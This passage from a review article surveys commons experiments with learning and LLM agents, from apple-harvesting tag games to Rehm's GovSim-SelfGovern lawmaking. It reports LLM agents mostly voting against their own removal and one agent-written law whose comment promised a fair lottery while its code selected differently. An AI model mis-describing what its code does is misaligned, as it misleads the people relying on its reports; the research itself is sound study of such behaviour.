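Removing the record of past moves had no detectable effect because the agents' choices depended mostly on their assigned personalities, with "feeling" types cooperating 76 percent of the time and "thinking" types 22 percent. Since the agents hardly used the record, errors in it would hardly affect them either.

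### When misjudging punishment helps

*Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) presents a model in which errors of perception make cooperation easier to establish. A group of 20 agents could maintain a shared resource by policing itself. Each agent can contribute, which lowers its payoff by 1, contribute and also monitor the others, or contribute nothing and risk punishment. Each monitor makes five checks, and each punishment lowers the free-rider's payoff by 1, so a free-rider loses an average of 5/20, or 0.25, per monitor. Contributing therefore gives a higher payoff than free-riding only when there are more than four monitors. The rules would benefit everyone if enough agents enforced them, but nobody gains by being among the first to join.

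Anagnou and his co-authors then made agents misjudge the expected punishment by multiplying it by a random number between 0.25 and 4. Cooperation took hold from a wider range of starting groups, and widening the noise to between 0.125 and 8 strengthened the effect. The researchers call the noise unbiased because agents are equally likely to overestimate and underestimate the punishment. They explain the effect by noting that an agent facing a very small risk can greatly overestimate it but can't underestimate it by much.

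The noise is biased upward on average, though. If half the multipliers are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1 and the other half between 1 and 4, their mean is 1.56. The average agent then expects 56 percent more punishment than it would receive, so three monitors are enough to deter it instead of five. Simply exaggerating the risk would have a similar effect, and the researchers found that multiplying everyone's estimate by 1.5 did help cooperation. When they instead added or subtracted random amounts with an average of zero, cooperation and free-riding both became less stable, with no clear advantage for either. To find out whether varied perceptions help in themselves, they would need multipliers that average exactly 1.

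This result is consistent with noise harming tit for tat, because the errors affect different decisions. A tit-for-tat player who mistakes cooperation for defection retaliates against someone who cooperated. An agent that overestimates its risk of punishment decides not to free-ride, and no innocent agent suffers. Anagnou and colleagues similarly distinguish noisy perceptions of punishment from noise in the punishment itself. In an experiment they cite, noise in the punishment itself reduced contributions.

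The effect of errors also depends on the starting point. Errors reduce a pair of tit-for-tat players from full cooperation to cooperating half the time, but they would raise a pair stuck in mutual defection to the same level. Errors may therefore help a group that has yet to establish cooperation, though they would damage that cooperation later.

Observation noise changes an outcome only if agents act on what they see, and Qiu's agents hardly acted on their history. The error must also be large enough to change a decision. A fisher can make this less likely by taking 8 tons instead of 10, which lowers its risk of appearing to exceed 12 tons from 16 to 2.3 percent but gives up a fifth of its catch. The effect lasts only if later actions keep it going. Tit for tat turns one misreading into a long series of retaliations, but a group can stop the first mistake from causing more by forgiving,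 averaging several observations or checking a report against other evidence.

None of these LLM experiments carries out agents' actions accurately while adding random errors to how other agents see them. GovSim would suit this test because the mayor already announces every catch. An experimenter could add a random error of about 2 tons to each announcement while removing the true catch from the lake. Telling only some groups the size of the error would show whether agents allow for it. In another version, accused fishers could dispute the announcement in the group chat, which would show whether honest fishers can clear themselves and whether those who overfished use the same excuse.

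## Exclusion by territory: learning agents that guard part of the resource

GovSim's fishers can complain about an agent that overfishes, but they can't keep it off the lake. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) gave learning agents a way to exclude each other and let them learn how to use it. The resource in their game is spread across a map, so an agent can guard one part and leave the rest to the others.

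### The commons game

The agents walk around a grid and collect apples. An apple can grow back where an agent took it, and it grows back faster when other apples are nearby.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

If the agents take every apple in a patch, none grow back there until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the map resets. The apples can therefore disappear from one patch and keep growing in another, unlike the fish in GovSim's lake.

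Each agent sees only the 20 squares ahead of it and 10 to either side. It can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam that tags any agent in its path. A tagged agent is out of the game for 25 steps. Tagging carries no reward or fine, but it takes harvesting time from both the target and the tagger, which has to chase and aim. In the laboratory experiments the game is based on, people could instead pay to fine each other. Perolat and colleagues consider tagging more realistic because it affects play as well as the scores.

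The twelve agents learn by a method called Q-learning. Each estimates how much reward every available action will eventually bring, and corrects its estimates as rewards arrive. At first it acts entirely at random, but the share of random actions gradually falls to a tenth, and the rest of the time it picks the action with the highest estimate. The agents can't talk, and each learns only from its own reward.

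### Four measures of a group

An agent's own score is a poor guide to the state of the orchard, so Perolat and colleagues define four measures for the whole group.

Efficiency is the number of apples the group collects per step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. If *N* agents collect *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on up to *R*ₙ apples, then

equality = 1 − (sum of |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*N* × total apples).

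This equals 1 when everyone collects the same amount. When one of twelve agents collects everything, it is 1/12, or about 0.08.

Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and one that strips the map by step 500 scores about 250. The score measures when apples are collected, not how many are left, so a group that waited and then ate everything in the last hundred steps would score about 950.

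Peace is the average number of agents not in a time-out. Each tag puts an agent in a time-out for 25 steps, so it takes 40 tags in an episode to lower peace from 12 to 11.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes. The agents began by wandering at random and gradually learned to seek out dense patches, but they weren't yet good enough to exhaust them. Tagging didn't benefit the agents, so they soon stopped tagging.

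Then the agents became too good at harvesting. At the worst point, they emptied the map about halfway through the episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Their rewards hadn't changed, so the drop came from their improved skill.

From about episode 1,500 the group recovered. The agents had learned that when apples were scarce, they could tag a rival and eat the apples it would have eaten. Over time they tagged each other even when apples were plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often used up the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability ended up considerably lower.

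Agents also had reason to tag more than was good for the group. In a separate analysis, Perolat and colleagues mixed agents that tagged with agents that didn't. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers got higher returns than non-taggers in every mix, so each agent did better by tagging. But the average return was highest when seven of the agents didn't tag. Some tagging protects the apples, but past a certain point the group presumably loses more apples to missed harvesting time than tagging saves.

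### Fewer harvesters, or a stake in the future

Tagging could protect the apples in two ways. While a tagged agent sits out, one fewer agent is harvesting, which is how Perolat and colleagues explain the recovery. An agent that keeps rivals out of a patch also has the same reason for restraint as a sole owner of the lake.

Suppose one apple remains in a patch, and six bare squares can regrow apples because they are near it. Each square has a 1 percent chance of regrowing an apple per step, so sparing the last apple yields about 0.06 new apples a step. The agents value a reward 1 percent less for every step they wait, so this future supply is worth about 6 apples now. An agent with the patch to itself should therefore leave the last apple alone. If twelve agents share the new apples equally, each can expect the equivalent of only half an apple now, so it does better to eat the last one, even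 if all the others would have spared it.

Disabling the beam doesn't separate these explanations, because it prevents both time-outs and guarding. In a more informative run, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It kept to a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them out of it and collected more apples. Its territory generally stayed healthy while the other eleven stripped most of the map. Having fewer harvesters overall would have helped everywhere, so it can't explain this difference.

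Still, the territory might have survived only because it had one harvester. The researchers made the open map too large for one agent to strip, so the tagger may not have needed restraint. Better evidence of restraint comes from an agent they trained alone on a map so small that even random movement sometimes removes every apple. It learned a nearly optimal route that let the apples grow back. Since it was always the only harvester on that map, the improvement must have come from how it harvested.

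Both mechanisms are therefore credible, but these experiments don't show how much each contributed to the recovery on the open map. A researcher could find out by disabling the beam and removing agents at random, as often as tagging had. If the orchard recovered just as well, having fewer harvesters would be enough. To check whether a territory also needs a restrained owner, the researcher could take an agent from the period of collapse, stop its learning, and give it sole use of the tagger's territory.

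### Walls, entrances and unequal land

Perolat and colleagues next let all twelve agents tag and varied how easily the agents could defend an area. They used three maps with apples in the same positions. On the first, walls enclosed four regions with one entrance each. The second had two more entrances to each region, and the third had no interior walls.

Outcomes were less equal when agents could more easily keep others out. The researchers plot how equality varied between runs but don't state averages. Equality could fall to 0.33, for example, if a different agent held each of the four regions, those four harvested equally and the other eight got nothing.

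They also followed the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes. On the map with single entrances, this agent stayed far ahead for a long time before the others caught up. With more entrances or no walls, learning early brought no such advantage.

A fourth map again had one entrance to each region, but the apples in the top left corner stood closer together and so regrew faster. The agents competed for the richer region, and on this map the others never caught up with the early leader. All the agents had the same abilities, so the leader's advantage came from learning sooner.

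The effect of the walls on the apple supply is less clear. Perolat and colleagues conclude that sustainable harvesting emerges more readily in privatised areas, but for these four maps they report only equality and individual rewards. Their evidence on sustainability comes from the single tagger on the open map.

### The Melting Pot tests

Three of the same researchers later helped turn the game into a standard test. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of games in which agents train with one another and then play with unfamiliar agents. It includes three orchards for sixteen players, all with tagging. Commons Harvest: Open has no rooms. In Closed, the apples grow in rooms that one agent can defend. In Partnership, defending a room takes two agents, who also have to trust each other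 not to overharvest. Apples regrow between two and ten times more slowly than in the 2017 game, depending on how many other apples are nearby.

The researchers trained three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version whose agents shared all their rewards. The table gives the average number of apples per agent before any strangers arrived. Each range covers the three algorithms. Only figures within a row are comparable, because the maps differ from row to row.

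| Map | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents | Agents moving at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 16.1–16.3 | 51.2–65.7 | 30.0 |
| Closed | 50.6–99.4 | 16.8–27.6 | 0.3 |
| Partnership | 19.0–21.1 | 20.1–45.3 | 0.2 |

On the open map, the selfish agents collected about half as many apples as agents moving at random. The agents of 2017 recovered within a few thousand episodes, but these had not recovered after about a million episodes, or a billion steps. The slower regrowth or the larger group may explain the difference. Giving agents a beam doesn't reliably prevent them from depleting the apples on an open map.

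In Closed, the selfish agents did best by a wide margin. In Partnership, where no agent can hold a room alone, they lost that lead. Agents could tag on all three maps, which suggests that having a territory one agent can defend matters more than being able to remove rivals. The prosocial agents may have done poorly in Closed partly because an agent that shares all rewards gains as much from a neighbour's apple as from its own, so it has less reason to guard a door. Leibo and colleagues also note that sharing rewards makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions produced them.

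Agents that guarded rooms also lost less when strangers joined them. The most successful selfish agents in Closed averaged 99.4 apples among themselves, 96.8 when strangers took two of the sixteen places and 91.4 when they took six. The most successful prosocial agents in Open averaged 65.7, 24.5 and 13.4. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because strangers in Closed harvested sustainably when they captured a room, while those in Open stripped whatever they could reach. But an agent guarding the only door to a room depends much less on what strangers would do with the apples.

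Open has since become a test for new training methods, in a seven-player version from 2022. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a score of 1.63 for its method in groups of five copies of the trained agent and two selfish agents. An agent acting at random scores 0, and a selfish agent trained for a billion steps scores 1. The method beat every other in the comparison, but selfish agents do badly on this map, so a score above 1 is less impressive than it sounds. The score is also for the best of ten trained agents, as the rules of an earlier contest specified, so it probably overstates what a typical training run would produce.

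### Conflict and enclosure

One could fairly object that none of this is cooperation. On the open map of 2017, the apples lasted because agents kept knocking each other out of the game. In the walled maps, whoever held a room took apples that everyone could otherwise have reached. This resembles enclosure, the historical conversion of common land into private holdings, which can preserve the land while depriving most of its users. In the run with a single tagger, even the resource fared badly overall, since most of the map ended up bare. The tagger could also exclude others without anyone's consent, whereas a group that expels a member by vote needs agreement among its members.

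Perolat and colleagues present their work as descriptive, meaning that they study what emerges when agents learn alongside each other. They put "solved" in quotation marks when they write about the tragedy of the commons, and attribute the result to a smaller effective population. However, they contrast description with the search for an optimal learning rule, so by "descriptive" they mean that they aren't recommending algorithms, not that they have no advice about property. They also suggest that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful way to promote sustainable use, which goes beyond description.

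Territories can also form without fighting. Perolat and colleagues cite a 2008 laboratory experiment by Janssen and Ostrom, in which people playing a similar game often cooperated by dividing the resource into separate areas. The agents that Perolat and colleagues studied could not have negotiated such a division, because they could not bargain or appeal to an authority.

The objection applies more strongly to the Melting Pot tests, which reward the behaviour that the 2017 paper was meant to describe. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that they describe the Closed tests as if exclusion were the best solution. They note that agents could in principle take turns in the rooms and collect just as much with less inequality. This would require considerable trust, and the researchers had never seen agents learn to do it spontaneously.

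Their main score wouldn't favour turn-taking anyway, because it is an average over the agents under test. If seven agents collect 140 apples, the score is 20 whether each gets 20 or one gets all 140. Equality, however, is 1 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. Leibo and colleagues had proposed measuring equality as a secondary score, but only among the strangers. Reporting it for the trained agents as well would show the difference. Later users can easily repeat the original assumption. For example, a paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), which uses Closed and Partnership among its tests, describes the rooms in Closed as encouraging agents to defend them.

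Equality alone isn't a sufficient measure either. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) compares three kinds of learning agent in Harvest, another apple-gathering commons. Two of them improved quickly, then declined, and by the end of training left hardly any apples on the map. The third kind, which had an added preference for altruism and fairness, learned more slowly but kept up a steady harvest throughout the episode. Equality was high for all three, including the two that depleted the apples.

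The successful agents show that a group can preserve an orchard without fencing it off if the designer changes what its members value. Leibo and colleagues' prosocial agents also preserved the orchard on the open map, until agents that didn't share those values joined them.

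## Exclusion by vote or rule: removing members from the group

A single learning agent with a beam can drive rivals out of an orchard. Groups can also exclude members by a collective decision or a fixed rule, as when an authority revokes a fishing licence. This requires someone to decide whom to remove, when, and whether to let them return, and someone willing to enforce the decision.

### Why exclusion can pay where punishment does not

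Punishing a free rider usually makes the punisher worse off while the whole group benefits, so each member would rather leave it to others. In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, Sasaki and Uchida (2013) showed that exclusion can avoid this problem because the excluder gets part of what the free rider would have taken.

The model is a public goods game. In one version, each of five players contributes either 1 unit or nothing to a pot. The pot triples, and all five share it equally. A contributor gets back only 0.6 of its own unit, a loss of 0.4. Suppose one player contributes, the other four defect, and fining or excluding a defector costs the contributor 0.1.

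| What the contributor does | Its payoff | Payoff of each defector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fines all four | −0.8 | 0.6 minus the fine |
| Excludes all four | 1.6 | 0 |

The excluder keeps the whole pot of 3, so it comes out ahead if each exclusion costs less than 0.5. If players imitate whoever earns most, a few excluders can take over a population of defectors, but a few punishers can't, however large their fines, because most defectors never meet one.

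Some contributors may still leave the excluding to others. Within any one group, they earn more than the excluders because they avoid the cost of excluding. But they sometimes have to share a pot with defectors, which excluders never do, so excluders can earn more on average while some defectors remain. When defectors are punished rather than excluded, contributors who leave the punishing to others have no such disadvantage, so punishers gradually die out and defection returns.

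In Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017), *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, exclusion always outperformed the matching form of punishment, whether individuals acted alone or through a common pool. Groups can also exclude people before they join. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated groups that judged candidates by reputation. Cooperation lasted when every member had to approve a newcomer, but not when anyone could join.

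### Costs and deadlines

Exclusion is harder to establish in larger groups. In Sasaki and Uchida's game, the most a lone excluder can spend on removing each defector without losing out falls from 0.5 in a group of five to 0.22 in a group of ten. In the group of five, an excluder who can remove only one defector loses, because it shares its pot of 3 with three others and gets back 0.75 after contributing 1. It must remove at least three of the four defectors to profit.

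Exclusion must also work reliably, especially while excluders are rare. If attempts don't reduce the excluder's payoff and succeed independently, a lone excluder among four defectors needs a success rate of about 41 percent to gain from contributing. When four excluders each try to remove a single defector, a success rate of about 5 percent is enough to make defection unprofitable.

Sasaki and Uchida assume that excluders can identify defectors at little or no cost. If excluders have to pay for monitoring, they earn less than ordinary contributors whenever there are no defectors, and the population loses its protection against defectors. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) adds a monitoring cost to a version of the game that lasts ten rounds on average. An excluder pays 0.1 for monitoring and 0.4 for each defector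 it expels. Expulsion takes place in a fixed round and is permanent.

The result is a cycle. Defectors exploit contributors and spread, excluders then displace the defectors, and contributors displace the excluders because monitoring lowers the excluders' payoffs. Averaged over the cycle, contributors are the most common of the three. But this happens only if excluders expel defectors early enough. An excluder among four defectors loses 0.4 in each round before it expels them and gains 2 in each round afterward.

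| Round of expulsion | Losses before | Gains after | Cost of monitoring and expulsion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 1.7 | 18.3 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 4 | 1.7 | −0.9 |

If expulsion comes in round 9 or later, excluders can't spread among defectors, and defection takes over. The calculation assumes that excluders never expel a contributor by mistake.

### Removing anyone leaves more for the rest

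Members of a commons can also gain by excluding someone who isn't free riding, because fewer people then share the resource. The lake produces the same amount of fish however many people share it, so when it is full, expelling any one of five fishers raises the sustainable share from 10 tons each to 12.5. In the repeated public goods game, expelling one of five contributors gains the others nothing, because the next pot falls from 15 to 12 and the remaining four still get 3 each.

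Removing an honest fisher can even keep a greedy one from depleting the lake. Suppose four fishers take 10 tons each, the fifth takes more, and nobody changes their catch after an expulsion. Expelling one of the four then cuts the total catch by 10 tons, which may be enough to sustain the fish stock.

| Fifth fisher's catch | Total before | Total without the fifth fisher | Total without an honest fisher |
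|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 52 | 40 | 42 |
| 18 | 58 | 40 | 48 |
| 24 | 64 | 40 | 54 |

In the first two rows, the group gets below the 50-ton threshold whichever fisher it expels. It has to expel the fifth fisher in particular only when that fisher takes more than 20 tons. A lake's survival after an expulsion is therefore weak evidence that the group identified the culprit.

A selfish majority could also keep expelling members. Three of the five fishers could vote out the other two and take 16.7 tons each. Two of those three could then vote out the third and take 25 tons each. So even a fisher who isn't a target of the first vote has reason to oppose it.

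### Laws that agents write for themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let LLM agents decide such questions themselves. His simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, uses the GovSim fishery, but each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round. An agent that catches less must draw on its savings, and if these don't cover the shortfall, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

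After each harvest, the agents discuss what to do and may propose laws, written as short Python programs. A law can cap catches, set penalties, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove members. The software first tests each proposal in a sandbox, a copy of the simulated world. If the software rejects a law, for example because it would create resources from nothing, the agent that proposed it gets up to two chances to repair it. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, and vote on it. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

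Rehm compared three levels of scarcity, which differ only in how many fish the lake can hold. All three start with a full lake of 100 tons.

| Setting | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch at the end | Needed by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 |

Under duress, all five can survive only by saving enough of the early surplus to cover the later shortfall. Under fatal scarcity, the lake can feed at most four of the five to the end, and those four need exactly 28 tons.

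Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, with five runs per model in each condition. Under abundance, 21 of 40 groups without lawmaking (52.5 percent) lasted all twelve rounds with nobody starving, compared with 30 of 40 groups that could make laws (75.0 percent). The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211), so the evidence for a benefit is only suggestive.

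Exclusion can explain little of that improvement. Of the 226 laws the groups passed under abundance, 160 capped catches and only three could remove a member.

Lawmaking made almost no difference when fish were scarce. Under duress, 5 percent of groups avoided starvation both with lawmaking and without it. Under fatal scarcity, only one of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and none of the 40 without laws did.

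### Why the groups rejected removal

Under fatal scarcity, the agents proposed 147 laws that could remove members but passed only five. Rehm identifies the vote as the obstacle, since the agents had evidently thought of removing members. Of the 118 proposals whose preview named the agents who would be removed, 91 would have removed at least two at once. The named agents voted in favour 6 percent of the time, and those who would have stayed only 18 percent.

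Only one of the 91 passed. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. It passed in the only run with lawmaking in which nobody starved. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. Since all five had been there from the start, their order in the program's list seems to have decided who stayed.

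With a full lake of 56 tons, the group would have had to lose only one member, but after overfishing it has to lose more. If only 40 tons are left, the sustainable catch is 20 tons, which feeds two agents. Across the versions of fatal scarcity, all seven groups that first removed someone in the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. This doesn't prove that early removal saved them, since groups that act early may simply be better run, but the arithmetic is a good reason to think it helped.

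Rehm also tried three changes to the groups facing fatal scarcity. When the agents could reason at length before proposing and voting, 27.5 percent of groups avoided starvation, and all of these groups did so by removing members. The same percentage avoided starvation when the treasury started with 100 units, but ten of those eleven groups kept all five agents. With a shortfall of 7 tons a round, 100 units last fourteen rounds, so the agents had little need to remove anyone.

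The third change let a single agent enact laws without a vote. Every removal law then took effect, yet only 15 percent of groups avoided starvation. The vote therefore wasn't the only obstacle. However, these groups made fewer laws than any others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

Rehm's main measure can count a group as successful even if it deliberately removed members, so a group that ends with one agent scores the same as a group that keeps all five. With longer reasoning, the groups that lasted twelve rounds ended with an average of only 2.2 agents, including groups that lost some to starvation. Longer reasoning and the treasury both scored 27.5 percent on the main measure, but averaged over all 40 runs, 0.8 agents survived with longer reasoning and 1.4 with the treasury.

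### Voting for a removal that comes later

In a separate experiment, Rehm took one law from a run and asked agents to vote on edited versions of it. The law got 8 percent of the votes when it removed an agent immediately and the preview named that agent, but 55 percent when it deferred the removal, so that the preview named no one.

To check whether voters were simply more willing to pass any deferred law, Rehm paired each version with one that raised the selected agent's catch limit instead of removing the agent. Support for removal was 52 percentage points lower than support for raising the limit when the law was immediate and named the agent, but only 8 points lower when the law was deferred.

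The voters generally understood that the deferred law could remove members. Two thirds of them mentioned the removal in explaining their vote when they saw only the summary, and 80 percent did when they saw only the code. Showing the code lowered support for both versions, to 4 percent for the immediate removal and 35 percent for the deferred one.

Delay seems to matter more than anonymity. In a follow-up, immediate removal got 15 percent of the vote when the preview showed only that one agent would be removed, and 9 percent when it included the name. Deferred removal without a name again got 55 percent. Naming the agent reduced support for deferred removal by 39 points among agents voting on their own removal, but by only 6 points among those voting on someone else's.

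A deferred removal is also a milder proposal, because it may never happen. In the full simulations, 28 of the 31 passed laws that named a victim were followed by a removal, compared with 24 of the 66 that named nobody. An agent that expects the lake to recover can reasonably support a rule for emergencies while opposing an expulsion today. The experiment shows that delay makes removal easier to pass, but not how much of the effect comes from uncertainty about whether the removal will happen. Telling voters how likely the future removal was would help to separate the effects of delay and uncertainty.

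### What makes an agent vote for its own removal

Rehm used a simpler law, which permanently removed one named agent, to test how the wording of the prompt affected votes. With no added note, agents voted for their own removal 4 percent of the time under abundance, 8 percent under duress and 34 percent under fatal scarcity. With the same law and the lake in the same state, a note telling agents to act in their own interest lowered the fatal-scarcity figure to 2.5 percent, while a note about duty to the community raised it to 91 percent.

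Rehm concludes that the agents have almost no stable disposition towards sacrifice. But the two notes aren't neutral descriptions of the same choice. The communal note calls it a virtue to support hard rules that make an agent leave when the group's survival requires it, so an agent that follows instructions would likely vote yes. The swing is evidence that prompts can steer these votes, but it is weaker evidence of what the models would do without such guidance, for which the 34 percent is the better figure.

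Averaged over the three levels of scarcity, the communal note raised agents' support for their own removal by 36 points but their support for removing another agent by only 6, even though its wording was about making a fellow agent leave.

Support for removing another agent fell by 10 points when the prompt included a note that the agent would not survive long, and by 28 points when it included a note that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning. Rehm takes this to mean that the agents care more about procedure than about harm to a peer. A simpler explanation is that the second note gave voters a rule that forbade the removal, because the proposal met neither condition.

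### Voting by label

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) studies votes to remove members when agents have no misconduct to judge. In its Exclusion game, 9 to 25 agents from different model families voted each round on which peer to remove, and removal required about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeded if it shrank to a set size before time ran out, and no agent gained anything by surviving.

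The researchers looked for blocs of agents that voted alike and scored how closely these matched model families, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (an exact match). Scores were at most 0.08 when agents couldn't see each other's family, and between 0.55 and 0.76 when the prompts showed it. Scores were nearly as high when the researchers shuffled the family labels, so the blocs followed the labels rather than any real similarity between models. Labels also made agreement harder. Groups of twelve that saw the true labels succeeded 61 percent as often as those that saw none.

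The agents had no shared resource and no record of anyone's behaviour, so a label was one of the few things they could use to coordinate. They might pay less attention to it if they could see who had overfished. But an experimenter who wants votes to reflect behaviour should hide the labels or, better, test whether agents are more likely to expel a member with a given catch when its label is in the minority.

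### A planner that excludes and readmits

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) gave the decision to an outside planner. Four human players shared a pool of 200 units for 40 rounds. Each round, the planner gave out units from the pool, and each player chose how many to keep as earnings and how many to return. Returned units grew by 40 percent, but the pool could not exceed 200. If the planner gave out the whole pool, the players had to return about 71 percent of it to keep the pool the same size. With a full pool, that left about 57 units a round for the players to keep between them.

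The researchers compared simple rules for dividing the pool. Under equal shares, every player received a quarter of the pool, even if they had returned nothing, and the pool usually ran out. Under proportional shares, each player's fraction of the pool equalled their fraction of what the group had returned in the previous round. A player who returned nothing therefore received nothing and had nothing to return in the next round, so a single refusal excluded them permanently. Players could return only whole units, so a player whose share fell below 1 had to keep it and was excluded without having refused.

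The third planner was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the players' total earnings. The researchers trained it on simulated players that imitated people's earlier choices. Like proportional shares, it cut off players who returned too little, but typically for only one to five rounds. It then offered them more, enough to start contributing again. It was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was full.

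Koster and colleagues tested each planner on 40 new groups of people.

| Planner | Games in which the pool lasted | Games that ended with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% |
| Learned planner | 65% | 55% |

The last figure is probably a share of all 40 games. The paper describes it as a share of the 26 games that lasted, but 55 percent of 26 isn't a whole number. The learned planner sustained the pool only slightly more often than proportional shares did, but it kept far more people in the game. Koster and colleagues report that it also produced about 150 percent more earnings than proportional shares, with much less inequality.

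The planner's goal did not require it to keep every player in the group. One reliable player who received the whole pool could keep as many units a round as four reliable players together. In practice, bringing players back seems to have worked better for getting units returned than relying on those who were left.

The neural network was hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitated it. If the pool holds *R* units, the rule divides a fraction *w* = (*R*/200)²² of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player returned in the last round. A player who returned nothing therefore receives only a share of the equally divided part.

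| Units in the pool | Part divided equally | Share of a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

The rule excludes non-contributors when the pool falls and readmits them when it is nearly full, without keeping a record of offences. Readmitting them earlier would give them too little to take part properly. Earnings under this simple rule were about the same as under the neural network in one experiment and somewhat lower than under a retrained version in another. Inequality was lower under the rule in both experiments.

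Players also found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. But the researchers had explained how the rule worked and described only the goal of the neural network, so some of the preference may come from the explanation rather than the allocations.

### Who decides, for how long and against whom

The planner took no share of the pool, so it could not gain by cutting off a reliable player. The voters at Rehm's lake could gain if someone else left and lose everything if they left themselves. This difference in interests may explain much of the contrast between the two experiments, but the experiments also differ in most other ways, including that one used people and the other used language models.

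| Case | Who decides | Can members return? | Whom it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-exclusion model | Each excluder | No | Defectors |
| GovSim-SelfGovern | A majority of members | In principle, by another law | Whoever the law selects |
| Exclusion game | About two thirds of members | No | Whoever the voters agree on |
| Learned planner | An outsider | Yes, usually within five rounds | Mostly players who return too little |

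A temporary ban gives an overuser a reason to change and limits the damage when the group has accused the wrong agent. Under fatal scarcity, better behaviour isn't enough, because five agents need 35 tons however well they fish. Permanently removing one rations the food, whereas the shortage would return when a three-round ban ended. Under abundance, the lake can feed everybody, so permanent removal does more harm than an equally effective catch limit.

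Neither experiment separates the effect of removing an overuser from that of having fewer users. A researcher could test this in GovSim's lake simulation by including one agent that always takes 18 tons and comparing three versions. In the first, the program expels this agent after a month, and in the second it expels one of the others at random. In the third, it bans the overuser for two months and then lets it return with a normal catch. If the lake lasts equally long in the first two versions, expelling the overuser has no benefit beyond reducing the group's size. The third version would show whether the lake can recover without permanently removing anyone.

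## Starting conditions: initial stock, unequal rights and the mix of strategies

Two groups can follow the same rule at the same lake and end up differently because one started with fewer fish. Whether this happens depends on how the catch responds to the stock. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the stock doubles each month up to that limit. The table shows the stock at the start of each month for a group that always catches 30 tons and for one that always catches 40 percent of the stock.

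| Month | 30 tons, from 70 | 30 tons, from 50 | 40 percent, from 70 | 40 percent, from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 84 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 72 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 86 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If the group catches a fixed 30 tons each month, a stock of 60 tons falls to 30 and then doubles back to 60. This balance is unstable because the doubling also doubles any deviation from 60 tons. A lake that starts with 70 tons is soon full, while one that starts with 50 is empty after three catches. If the group instead catches 40 percent of the stock each month, the remaining 60 percent doubles to 120 percent of the previous stock, so the stock grows by a fifth each month until the lake is full. This happens from any starting stock that leaves at least 5 tons after the first catch.

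A fixed total catch keeps the stock steady only when the stock is twice the catch, so five fishers who each take 10 tons, whatever the stock, keep a full lake at exactly 100 tons. If an accident reduces the stock to 98 tons and they don't cut back, they empty the lake in the sixth month. Fishers who always take exactly half the stock keep it at its starting level, whether that is 98 tons or 40. A group can therefore calculate the sustainability threshold correctly, fish up to it every month, and never recover from a poor start.

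### A boss and a king

SovSim, the simulation in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, keeps the starting stock the same and gives one member a better position. Four copies of a language model share a pool of 120 dollars for twelve rounds and can't talk to each other. An ordinary member can take up to 30 dollars a round. Whatever the group leaves doubles, up to 120, but the pool disappears if they leave less than 12. The sustainability threshold, the most they can take from a full pool and still have it refill, is 60 dollars, or 15 each.

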